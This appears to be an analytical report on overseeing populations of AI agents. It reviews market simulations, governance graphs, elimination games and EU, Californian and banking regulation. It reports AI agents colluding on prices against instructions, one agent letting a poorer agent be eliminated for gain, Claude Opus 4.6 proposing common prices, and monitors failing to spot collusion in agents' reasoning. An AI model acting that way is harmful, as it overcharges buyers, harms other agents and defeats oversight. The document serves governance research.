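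Aiersilan and Savitt also report a companion run in which the standard for accepting interactions could adapt. At *ρ* = 1, toxicity was 34% lower than with a fixed standard, and welfare was 137% higher. These results are more encouraging, but they describe the run only briefly and don't give the starting level of welfare. If the standard applies to the soft label, raising it must lower the average risk of accepted interactions. The run doesn't show whether real agents would become more selective if they were penalized for harm.

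### Taxes, audits, reputation and circuit breakers

Other tests varied the rules one at a time. They appear to start from the strict scenario, because their results match that scenario's when the settings are the same.

| Rule | Setting | Toxicity rate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction tax | None | 0.294 | 136 |
| Transaction tax | 30% | 0.313 | 72 |
| Random audits | None | 0.299 | 112 |
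| Random audits | Half of interactions | 0.300 | 107 |
| Reputation | Never fades | 0.292 | 118 |
| Reputation | Fades by 30% each epoch | 0.303 | 108 |
| Circuit breaker | Freezes agents above 0.20 | 0.335 | 38 |
| Circuit breaker | Freezes agents above 0.35 | 0.300 | 109 |
| Circuit breaker | Freezes agents above 0.50 | 0.333 | 144 |
| Circuit breaker | Freezes agents above 0.80 | 0.327 | 147 |

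The tax lowered the market's welfare and, if anything, made it slightly more toxic. Aiersilan and Savitt overstate the result when they call the tax a pure deadweight loss in this setting, because welfare in SWARM leaves out whatever the operator could do with the revenue. The tax also charges good and bad interactions alike, so this test provides little evidence about the database fee, which is meant to rise with the harm done.

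Audits made almost no difference. Aiersilan and Savitt suggest that the deterrent effect may already be at its maximum at low audit rates, or that the penalties are too small. The first suggestion is hard to reconcile with the fact that results were practically the same with no audits. A simpler explanation is that the agents follow scripts, so the threat of an audit can't change their behavior.

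The reputation test varied how quickly agents' reputations faded. The market did best when they never faded, perhaps because agents with a good record kept benefiting from it, but the differences are small.

Only the circuit breaker made much difference to toxicity, because freezing an agent removes it from the market whether or not it can learn. A threshold of 0.35 worked best. A threshold of 0.20 did worse on both measures than one so lenient that it probably never froze any agents. One likely reason is that a threshold of 0.20 would freeze even SWARM's honest agents, whose average label of about 0.74 means an estimated risk of 0.26.

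Tightening the breaker from the lenient setting to 0.35 reduced the agents' welfare by about 26%, but it also slightly lowered the toxicity rate and reduced harm to outsiders. With the strict scenario's payoffs, the average accepted interaction is worth about 0.40 units to agents and outsiders combined at the stricter breaker's toxicity rate of 0.300, but only about 0.21 at the lenient breaker's rate of 0.327. The stricter breaker is therefore better overall unless it prevents almost half of all interactions, and the 26% fall in welfare suggests that it prevents fewer than that.

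### Did strict rules really cost 40% of welfare?

In Aiersilan and Savitt's best-known result, strict governance reduced welfare by over 40% without improving safety. Welfare was 181 in the baseline and 108.5 in the strict scenario, and the toxicity rate was 0.300 in both.

These markets also differ in their agents and payoffs. The strict scenario adds a second opportunist and an adversarial agent that tries to do as much harm as possible to the baseline's five agents. In a harmful interaction, the two parties lose 1.5 units instead of 1, and outsiders lose 3 instead of 2. In a beneficial one, the parties gain 2.5 instead of 2. We therefore can't tell how much of the 40% was due to the rules.

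The circuit breaker test is a fairer comparison because it keeps the agents and payoffs the same. The strict scenario had a toxicity rate of 0.327 with the breaker almost disabled and 0.300 with it set at 0.35. The lower rate matches that of the baseline, which had better-behaved agents. So one of the strict rules made the market somewhat safer, but it also left the agents worse off. Nobody has reported a run with the strict scenario's agents and payoffs but no rules, which would show the combined effect of the rules.

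All of these rules would need testing on agents that can change their behaviour. Aiersilan and Savitt connected SWARM to language models, including Llama 3.1 8B. The agents based on that model made eight times as many proposals as the scripted agents and earned about the same payoffs. This shows that SWARM can score language-model agents, but not that they respond to a tax or an audit.

### The governance graph

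Pierucci and colleagues designed *Institutional AI* for agents that do respond to incentives, including selfish ones. Their system has three components:

- The graph lists the states an agent can be in, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and the legal moves between them. Each state determines what the agent may do, and each move has a condition that triggers it.
- The manifest is a public document that sets out the rules in a form that both people and machines can read.
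- The governance engine enforces them. Its Oracle watches public evidence, such as logs and prices, for violations, and its Controller applies the penalties.

The manifest's format comes from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, who divided institutional rules into standard parts. A rule states who must do what, under which conditions, and what happens if they don't (the "or else"). For example, every firm must choose its output independently, or else its status changes from "active" to "warned" when the Oracle finds evidence of collusion. Pierucci and colleagues argue that an instruction in a prompt lacks the "or else", so an agent has no reason to obey it when it gains more by disobeying.

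The simplest graph has two states, active and suspended. It is easy to understand, but a minor pricing oddity gets the same penalty as a cartel. Adding a warning state lets the system distinguish a first offence from a repeated one. A four-state version adds fines and ways for an agent to earn its way back. More states allow fairer penalties, but they also mean more settings to get wrong, from about three in the simplest graph to at least 18 in the four-state one.

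Pierucci and colleagues also claim that checking a graph is much easier than checking a population. An evaluator who tests every agent and every pair in a population of 1,000 has 499,500 pairs to examine on top of the individual agents. They argue that a graph needs checking only once, and that the work of tracking agents then grows in proportion to their number.

The problem is harder than this suggests. Among other things, the evaluator has to check that penalties exceed what agents can gain by breaking the rules, and that gain may depend on which other agents are present. A new agent might offer a more profitable conspiracy or a better way to hide one. The evaluator also has to confirm that the Oracle recognises violations reliably. Anthropic's pricing experiment showed that even identical prices can be hard to interpret.

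### Fining firms that divide a market

In a companion study, Pierucci and colleagues tested the governance graph on a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on their total output. They based the setup on an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which firms run by language models learned to divide a market between them without being able to communicate.

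Suppose two firms sell two goods, and the price of each good is 100 − *Q*/2, as in that earlier experiment, where *Q* is the total amount of that good produced. One firm can make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are reversed. If each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other is doing, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. But if each firm makes only its cheaper good, it can sell 60 units at 70 and earn 1,800. Dividing the market therefore raises each firm's profit by about 356 per round, and buyers pay more.

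To deter this, the expected penalty has to be at least as large as the gain:

*pS* ≥ Δ*π*,

where *p* is the probability of a penalty, *S* is its size and Δ*π* is the extra profit per round. If the Oracle catches the firms half the time, *S* has to be at least 711. This works if *p* is the chance of a penalty in each round. Pierucci and colleagues define it as the chance within a monitoring window, and if that window lasts several rounds, the firms collect the extra profit in every one of them. The penalty would then have to be several times larger.

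They compared three regimes. In the first, the firms tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also contained an unenforced ban on collusion. In the third, the governance graph applied, with warnings, fines and suspensions. Each round, every firm got a notice about its status, the penalties and how to return to good standing. The graph never changed a firm's decisions directly.

The firms ran on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Three of the six pairings used the same model for both firms, and the other three mixed them. There were 90 runs under each regime. Pierucci and colleagues rated each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe):

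- Without rules, the average rating was 3.1, and half of the runs were severe.
- The written ban made no reliable difference.
- With the governance graph, the average fell to 1.8, and 5.6% of runs were severe.

That is a large effect, and unlike SWARM's scripted agents, these agents could choose how to respond. But it doesn't show that the fines caused the change, because the governance graph also sent firms a new reminder every round based on what they had just done, while the written ban stayed the same. Adding a fourth regime with the notices but no penalties would show how much the penalties contribute.

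The rating also measures how the firms share the market, not what buyers pay. It combines specialisation (how unevenly a firm divides its output between the two goods) with concentration (how far one firm dominates each good), and compares both with ordinary competition. Lin and colleagues found that firms often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. In the example above, that pattern would count as severe collusion. But together the firms would produce 85 units of each good, which would sell for 57.50, less than the competitive price of about 63, and the firms would earn slightly less than under competition.

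A high rating can mean that the firms have raised prices, or only that each one is making what it makes most cheaply. A rule that punishes specialisation could raise costs by pushing production towards the less efficient firm. Because the Oracle checks for the same signs of market division that the rating uses, the firms could also lower their rating by making collusion less visible. A study that aims to protect buyers should treat prices and total output as its main results.

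### The same agents under five rules

A badly chosen rule can also cause harm. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) kept the agents and their task the same and changed only the rule that decides who suffers when a group fails.

Three agents share 12 units of resources and have to raise a certain total together. They have up to three rounds, and each decides how much to give. If they reach the total, all the remaining agents survive. If they are still short after the last round, all of them are eliminated. Elimination stands for consequences such as shutting an agent down or restricting its use. The rules differ in what happens when a round fails before the end:

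- Nobody is eliminated yet ("all or nothing").
- One agent is eliminated at random.
- The agents vote on whom to eliminate.
- The poorest agent is eliminated.
- The richest agent is eliminated.

There are 19 ways to divide the resources and 12 possible targets, which makes 228 contexts. Chen ran every context under all five rules with seven populations, each made up of copies of one model, for 33,924 games in total.

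These rules can give agents an incentive to let another be eliminated. Suppose three agents have 1, 5 and 6 units, and the target is 10. The two richer agents could reach it by themselves. But if the poorest agent is the one eliminated, they can contribute nothing in the first round, lose that agent, and contribute later. One agent wrote in its reasoning that contributing nothing would ensure another stayed the poorest and was eliminated.

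Chen also simulated a cooperative reference group. Its agents make random contributions 10% of the time. Otherwise they play the strategy that saves the most agents, out of those where no agent could do better by switching alone. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated.

| Population | All or nothing | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reference | 47 | 79 | 25 | 4 | 26 |
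| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0 | 15 | 32 | 34 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 13 | 13 | 16 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 18 | 35 | 19 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

Eliminating the poorest led to more losses than the reference for every population, by 11 to 67 percentage points. Random elimination and all-or-nothing both led to fewer losses than the reference for every population. Voting and eliminating the richest did better than the reference with some models and worse with others.

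### Is any rule a safe default?

Chen concludes that no rule is a safe default, including all or nothing and random elimination. This conclusion and the two rules' results against the reference are both right, because comparing a rule with the reference doesn't measure how safe it is.

The share of agents the reference loses depends heavily on the rule. It loses 79% under random elimination, so almost any population looks good by comparison, but only 4% when the poorest agent is eliminated, so almost any population looks bad. GPT-4.1 mini lost nearly the same share under both rules, 13% under random elimination and 16% when the poorest agent was eliminated. Yet compared with the reference, it did about 65 points better under random elimination and 12 points worse under the other rule.

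The comparison suggests only that groups could have done much better than they did when the rule targeted the poorest agent. An operator choosing a rule should look at the actual losses, and by that measure the best rule depends on the model. The all-or-nothing rule was safest for six populations, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 41% of its agents under it and only 9% under the rule that eliminates the richest agent. For four other populations, eliminating the richest agent was the worst rule.

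Although no rule is a safe default, all or nothing eliminated about 9% of agents on average across the seven populations, compared with about 19% for random elimination and 32% to 36% for each of the other rules. Someone who knew nothing about the agents would therefore have good reason to start with all or nothing. The two populations where it failed, though, were Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, which are probably the most capable of the seven models. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to rely on results from smaller models.

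The evidence against targeting the poorest is more consistent. It was not clearly the safest rule for any population in any of the 228 contexts, and a poorest agent was eliminated in 30% to 87% of games.

### Rules that tell agents whom to exploit

Chen then tested how much agents' behavior depends on being told who will suffer. In single-round games, GPT-5.1 agents that knew the poorest would be eliminated let that happen 81% of the time. When the prompt left out this information, the figure fell to 22%, and the average first contribution rose from 29% of the target to 129%.

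Chen interprets this as an effect of naming the victim, since the actual payoffs were the same. But removing the sentence also removed information, which changed the payoffs agents could expect. A selfish agent that knows it is safe has less reason to pay than one that might be next. Another test supports this simpler explanation. When the prompt kept the information but used neutral language, targeted elimination stayed at 84% in three-round games, close to the 87% with the original wording.

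Hiding the rule didn't work for long. Over three rounds, the poorest agent was eliminated 65% of the time even when agents weren't told the rule, because they saw who was eliminated first and worked it out. Hiding the rule that targets the richest also did harm, because rich agents no longer knew that they needed to pay to protect themselves, and losses rose by 29 percentage points.

This matters for the governance graph, which depends on public rules. A published penalty can deter an agent when it falls on whoever breaks the rule, as the fines in the Cournot market do. If the loss falls on someone else, the other agents learn from the published rule whom they can exploit.

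The results also count against the claim that a graph needs checking only once. If an operator had found the all-or-nothing rule harmless with Claude Haiku 4.5 and then switched to Gemini 3 Pro, losses would have risen from zero to 41% under the same rule. Chen therefore recommends approving a rule only for a particular setting and population, and testing it again whenever the model, prompt, resources or rule changes.

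Testing mixed populations would take more work. Three agents drawn from these seven models could form 84 different groups, and Chen tested only the seven in which all three agents run on the same model.

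## Population-level oversight beside model evaluation and law

Rules for a market of agents need somebody with the information and authority to enforce them. Developers already test their models, and governments already regulate AI companies, banks and online platforms. Oversight of a whole population would have to work alongside this testing and regulation.

### Replace, supplement or wait

Population-level measures could replace model tests, supplement them, or wait until the tests work better.

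There is a case for replacing model tests outright, though hardly anyone makes it. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, no developer can test an agent in every group it might join, and people ultimately care about the harm that happens. Pierucci and colleagues come closest to this view, since they want rules that work even when an agent's training has failed.

Population data arrive only after the agents have started work. That may be tolerable in a market where overcharged buyers can get refunds. But a model that can help somebody make a dangerous pathogen has to be tested before release, because one success among a billion harmless uses would be a disaster and would hardly change any average.

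The argument for waiting is that population measures have the same faults as model tests, including that models can recognise a test. Also, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes that many, though not all, of the group failures in its report on multi-agent systems start with a single agent's failure, which then spreads or is amplified.

But researchers can measure some outcomes without understanding any agent. The same report cites a study of German petrol stations, in which profit margins rose by roughly 36% in areas with two or three competing stations after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms were not language models. The researchers didn't need to test them to measure the rise in margins, and better tests would have added little.

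Tomašev and colleagues want to supplement model tests. Under their proposal, agents must meet a baseline safety standard to enter the market and renew their certificates as the tests improve. Overseers must also be able to stop an agent and any work it has delegated. This plan relies heavily on model tests, so the argument for waiting counts against part of it. If the entry test is weak, the other layers of defence must handle the unsafe agents that get through.

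An entry test also needs someone who can turn away the agents that fail it. Nobody can do that on the open internet, where agents from unrelated owners meet under no common authority.

Supplementing model tests with population measures still seems the best of the three options, because the two detect different harms. Deciding who should do the extra work is harder.

### What developers' frameworks leave out

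*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identifies a gap in the companies' own rules. It focuses on the first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, which defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that an AI model directly causes and that wouldn't have happened without it.

Kasirzadeh objects that several models could each stay below a risk threshold but together exceed it. An attacker might combine models that are individually safe, for example by giving a capable model the difficult but innocent-looking parts of a job and a model with weaker safeguards the rest. Automation in many fields could also add up to a catastrophe that no single system caused.

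The condition that the harm "wouldn't have happened without" the model can exclude every model that contributed to an attack. Suppose an attack needs any two of three models, and the attacker uses all three. The attack would still succeed if any one of them were removed, so by this definition none of the three caused it, and none of their developers has to account for a catastrophe.

She suggests building simulators to show what happens when models interact, but warns that the results may not carry over to the real world and that simulators shouldn't be the only safeguard. She also proposes revising the frameworks, adding others that cover collective risks, or making the frameworks part of regulation. A good reason to involve regulators is that a developer can revise its own framework but can't test its model against a competitor's unreleased one without the competitor's help.

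### What the EU AI Act counts

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" roughly as a large-scale risk to the EU market or society that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Although the term suggests a property of a population, the duties fall on the provider of each model, which has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The European Commission's *Article 51* covers a model if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

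A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens in the training data. By this estimate, a model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. If the developer instead trains four specialised models, each with 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, each takes about 3 × 10^24 operations. The total compute is the same, but the presumption applies to none of the four. A patchwork of specialised models could therefore fall outside a rule that covers a single general model.

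The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as one with systemic risk. The criteria, as reproduced by AI Act Documents, a website that publishes the Act, include the number of registered end-users. A model is also presumed to have a high impact on the EU market because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Reaching that number doesn't automatically make it a model with systemic risk, since reach is one criterion among several. None of the criteria covers how many copies of a model are running or how they are connected.

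The presumption may also cover too many models. AI Act Documents' *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces part of the EU's Code of Practice and includes a statement from the experts who led its drafting. These experts assumed that 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, but they cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within a few years. They want the Commission to update the threshold and apply the duties only to risks specific to the most advanced models.

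Focusing regulation on frontier models makes sense if the worry is a single model with dangerous new abilities, but it works badly for harms that ordinary models cause together. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), even small open models learned to keep prices high without an agreement. Regulators will see less of markets like these the more closely they concentrate on the frontier.

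### A chatbot with 159 million users

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to population-level oversight because it assigns its strictest duties according to how many people use a service. These duties apply to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission put ChatGPT in this group. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce systemic risks such as illegal content and harm to minors, elections, or users' physical and mental well-being. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* reports that ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation and that its search function had about 159.1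 million monthly EU users. OpenAI must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give approved researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global revenue.

These duties could produce some of the missing figures on how often chatbots harm their users. So far the public has depended on what companies choose to count and publish. An approved researcher could check a company's method or measure something it left out.

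However, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write that the duties apply to its search function, and that many questions will be settled only as supervision proceeds. If a person in crisis talks to ChatGPT for an hour and it never searches the web, it isn't clear that OpenAI has to include that conversation in its assessment, even though it is the kind that matters for mental health.

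Lawyers will also have to work out how the two laws fit together. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* warns that the new duties add to those in the AI Act and don't match them neatly.

The Digital Services Act has another gap for populations of agents, because it counts people and companies as users but not their software. A wholesale marketplace where 5,000 firms ran 50 million agents would have 5,000 users, far below the threshold.

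### Duties that concern interactions between agents

The EU's Code of Practice is the most specific official text on this point. A policy brief from Mila, a research institute in Montreal, says the Code lists collusion and miscoordination among the tendencies providers should evaluate in their models. Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* calls the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interactions.

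The Code has two important limits. First, the European Commission describes it as voluntary, one way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. Second, its safety chapter applies to providers of models and "not AI systems", although providers should take foreseeable uses and surrounding software into account. A developer could run several copies of its model in a simulated market, see no collusion, and comply with the Code without repeating the test with its competitors' agents.

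California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in damage. Harm that builds up through millions of small interactions doesn't meet that definition, however large the total. California has also made it easier to bring a price-fixing case without direct evidence of a conspiracy, which *Collusion Risks* calls a welcome first step.

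Governments also published guidance on agents in 2026, though it created no new legal obligations. Mila reports that Singapore's framework warns of system-wide risks, where one agent's mistake can quickly spread to others. Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance issued advice on adopting agents carefully. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources recommends both documents mainly as guidance on single agents.

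*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's memo from a 2026 workshop with the Brookings Institution, concludes that current frameworks aren't equipped for system-level risks. That seems true of binding law. The Code does mention collusion, but no law described here makes anyone responsible for a group of agents with different owners.

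### The precedent from banking

Financial regulators had to learn a similar lesson. Before the 2008 crisis, they mostly checked that each bank was sound. Suppose ten banks own the same bond, each can survive a 5% fall in its price, and a sale by any one bank lowers the price by 1%. Every bank passes a test in which it sells alone, but if a shock makes all ten sell, the price falls by 10% and they all fail.

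Macroprudential regulation is meant to prevent this by monitoring the financial system as a whole. After the crisis, governments set up bodies to do this, including the European Systemic Risk Board and the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Regulators can make banks hold more capital during a lending boom, and require extra capital from banks whose failure would do the most damage to others. They continued to supervise individual banks, so the precedent supports using population-level oversight to supplement model tests.

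These bodies have already raised concerns about AI. In 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, published *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. The main risks it identified included dependence on a few suppliers and the chance that firms with similar models would trade in the same direction. In 2025 the Bank of England's committee warned that a weakness in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In a second report that year, the Board found that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked good data.

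Since January 2025, the Digital Operational Resilience Act has let EU financial supervisors directly oversee a technology supplier if enough financial firms depend on it. This oversight is based on the population of customers, so a supplier can qualify even if its product has no faults. No comparable oversight covers an AI model that hospitals, retailers and local governments all use.

AI agents differ from banks in ways that limit the comparison. Banks need a licence and regularly report what they own and owe, while anyone can start a thousand agents in an afternoon without telling anyone. Financial losses can be added up in money, but many harms from agents have no common unit. Banks can also hold reserves to cover bad loans, whereas reserves can't undo harms such as the leak of a medical record.

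Timing is another problem, because regulators normally give banks up to 12 months to build the extra capital required in a boom, whereas AI agents can change their prices or strategies within seconds. A central bank can also lend to a sound bank during a panic, but no public body has an equivalent way to keep essential services going if a widely used model has to be switched off.

### Prices rise and nobody has agreed to anything

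Suppose four retailers sell similar goods on an online marketplace, and each uses a pricing agent from a different developer. All four developers have met their legal duties. The agents never exchange messages, but they can see each other's prices.

Each item costs a retailer $1, and 100 people a day consider buying one. As an illustration, let the share who buy from retailer *i* be

exp(8 − 4*p*ᵢ) / [1 + Σ exp(8 − 4*p*ⱼ)],

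where *p* is a price in dollars and the sum covers all four retailers. The 1 represents people who buy nothing. *Collusion Risks* uses a demand model of this type, but the figures here are invented.

If each agent chooses its best price for the day, given what the others charge, they all charge about $1.33 and each retailer earns about $8 a day. If they all charged $1.60, each retailer would earn about $14 a day. An agent that then cut its price to $1.40 would earn about $16 that day, but only about $10 a day after the others matched the cut. An agent that has seen its cuts matched before will therefore leave the price at $1.60. Buyers together then pay about $26 a day more than the same items would cost at the competitive price.

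*Collusion Risks* reports that agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1 tended towards this kind of outcome in simulated markets, even when they were instructed not to collude. A mixture of agents from four developers might behave differently, and real markets have more rivals and less predictable demand than the simulated ones. But the possibility is realistic enough to ask who would be responsible.

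It's hard to find anyone who was required to notice this pattern. The developers tested their own models before release and may never see these prices. The retailers see only that profits are up. The marketplace sees every price, but no law clearly requires it to look for the pattern. Buyers can see that goods cost more, but they don't know why.

The data are also split between the marketplace, which knows prices and sales, and the retailers, which each know their own costs. If the cost of an item had risen from $1 to $1.27, ordinary competition would also have produced a price of about $1.60. The marketplace therefore can't tell a cost increase from collusion unless the retailers share their costs or it can estimate them some other way.

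The agents' written reasoning might help reveal collusion. In a similar example, the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources imagines monitors finding collusive logic in the reasoning and the retailers withdrawing their agents. In *Collusion Risks*, however, experimenters deliberately steered agents towards highly collusive or highly competitive behaviour, and another language model couldn't tell the two groups apart by the meaning of their reasoning. Agents that nobody has steered may leave clearer evidence, but reasoning with no sign of collusion still wouldn't prove that they were competing.

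Several parties could intervene. A retailer can replace its agent, though it would probably lose money by doing so. The marketplace can suspend agents under its terms of use. A competition authority can investigate, but in most places it can impose a penalty only if someone has broken the law.

The four retailers probably aren't liable for price-fixing. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), American price-fixing liability depends on proving an agreement, a "meeting of the minds". The paper discusses the cases against RealPage, whose software set rents for competing landlords. Lawyers in those cases can at least point to one company at the centre, but no company plays that role among the four retailers. Tacit collusion, in which firms keep prices high without agreeing to, is largely legal in the major economies.

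An agent that openly proposes a cartel is easier to deal with because a court would have its messages, even though the court might struggle to say what the agent intended. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 4.6 suggested common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Would the proposed remedies work?

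The obvious remedy is to place a duty on the marketplace operator, because only the operator sees all the prices. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources suggests that operators require participants' agents to be tested together, collect monitoring data from them and watch for synchronised price changes. When an operator detects such changes, it should check whether costs have risen before suspending anyone. Otherwise it would punish honest retailers whenever a shared supplier raised its prices.

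But the operator may not want to find anything, because with a 15% commission it would earn about $22.80 a day at the higher price in the example and $19.60 at the competitive one. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a related problem, in which platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. The platform controlled the rankings and the sellers controlled the product descriptions. Without coordinating, they together did more than twice the harm to consumers that independent strategies would have done. This was a simulation, but it is a good reason to have someone outside the company check the operator's work. The governance graph that Pierucci and colleagues propose could help, since a regulator could inspect the market's rules without access to the agents' private code.

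*Collusion Risks* proposes a certification scheme in which an agent would have to behave competitively in simulations of similar markets before it could make decisions that affect a real one. Critics say the paper's own simulations are too simple, but it argues that real markets often have stable competitors and predictable demand, which make collusion easier. Critics also object that people may lawfully collude tacitly. The paper replies that the law tolerates tacit collusion because it is difficult for people to sustain and hard to prove, and that the first reason no longer holds if agents can sustain it easily.

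That is a good argument for testing the agents, but a weaker one for the paper's suggestion that regulators treat the use of such agents as implying an intention to collude. Some agents in its experiments colluded despite instructions not to, so the presumption would catch retailers who had tried to prevent collusion. A certificate also can't cover every group that an agent might join, and each update would create new groups. Certification would therefore have to be combined with monitoring of live markets.

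Tomašev and colleagues suggest holding groups of agents liable, much as corporate law holds a company responsible for what its staff do together. This works best when the group resembles a company, with an owner and money to pay damages. Four competing retailers share neither. A court could divide the $26 between them by market share, as California's Supreme Court allowed in 1980 for makers of the drug DES when victims couldn't tell whose product had harmed them. But the court would first need to find a wrongful act, and a higher price alone wouldn't prove one, because a fifth retailer that chose its own best price would also charge more once its rivals had become more expensive.

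They also want insurance, with premiums that rise with an agent's risk, and would bar entry to agents that insurers refuse to cover. Insurers would then have a reason to demand better safeguards. This could work for mistakes that lead to claims, such as a wrong payment. It does nothing about the four retailers as long as nobody can sue them, because insurers have no claims to pay.

Shared flaws are also a problem for insurers. If an insurer has 1,000 policyholders, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a year, a $20 million reserve is almost always enough as long as claims are independent. But if the policyholders all use the same model, a single flaw could cause all 1,000 claims in the same year, for a total of $1 billion.

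They also suggest licensing private auditors and insurers, which would compete to check that agents meet public safety goals. Competition could bring in expertise that governments lack, but it could also reward the most lenient overseer, as critics said it did among credit-rating agencies before 2008. Private oversight could also miss the problem in the marketplace case. If each of the four retailers hires its own overseer, each overseer will see only one agent responding sensibly to its rivals. Somebody has to oversee the market as a whole, and the companies in it shouldn't be able to choose who does.

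Incident reporting would help with harms that happen at a particular time. Developers of the most capable models already have to report serious incidents in the EU. The Code's drafters recognised that information about what led to an incident is often scattered, and may be lost by the time anyone looks for it. The Australian department adds that public databases mostly record dramatic failures after they become news, while organisations keep quieter failures to themselves. A regulator that received minor reports from four companies might spot a problem that none of them had seen. But a slow rise in prices includes no single event that would prompt a report.

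Public authorities may not always need to identify a wrongdoer before they act. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can investigate a whole market and order changes to it without finding that anyone broke the law. In the example, it could obtain the retailers' costs, establish that prices were too high, and require changes to the pricing agents without having to prove what any agent intended. The process can take well over a year, so it suits lasting overcharges better than sudden failures.

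### Who would do what

These tasks could be divided as follows. The arrangements on the left are partly in place, though they vary a lot between countries.

| Actor | Already exists somewhere | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Model tests and incident reports, which the EU requires for the most capable models | Tests with other developers' agents; certificates for agents that set prices |
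| Deployer | Liability for explicit price-fixing; voluntary guidance on agents | Compulsory insurance; a duty to share costs and agent logs with the marketplace |
| Platform | Risk assessments and outside audits for the largest services in the EU | A duty to monitor how agents interact and slow or stop them |
| Public authority | Competition inquiries; EU oversight of critical suppliers to financial firms | Licences for private overseers; joint analysis of data from several platforms |

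Each actor would do the part it has the best information for. A developer can look for dangerous abilities before anyone else has the model, and a deployer knows what its agent is supposed to do and what it may access. The platform can watch the interactions as they happen. Of the four, only a public authority could compel rivals to hand over their data and compare what happens on different platforms.

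That authority would need far more technical staff than most have. The EU safety chapter's drafters wanted the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people just to supervise model providers. Analysing prices and agent logs from dozens of marketplaces would be additional work.

The division also depends on having a platform. When agents deal with each other directly over the open internet, no operator holds the records or can suspend a participant. The Australian department expects controls in that setting to depend on voluntary standards and shared public infrastructure, such as systems that let one agent verify who owns another. Until those are widely used, an authority that noticed a problem might not be able to tell whose agents were involved.
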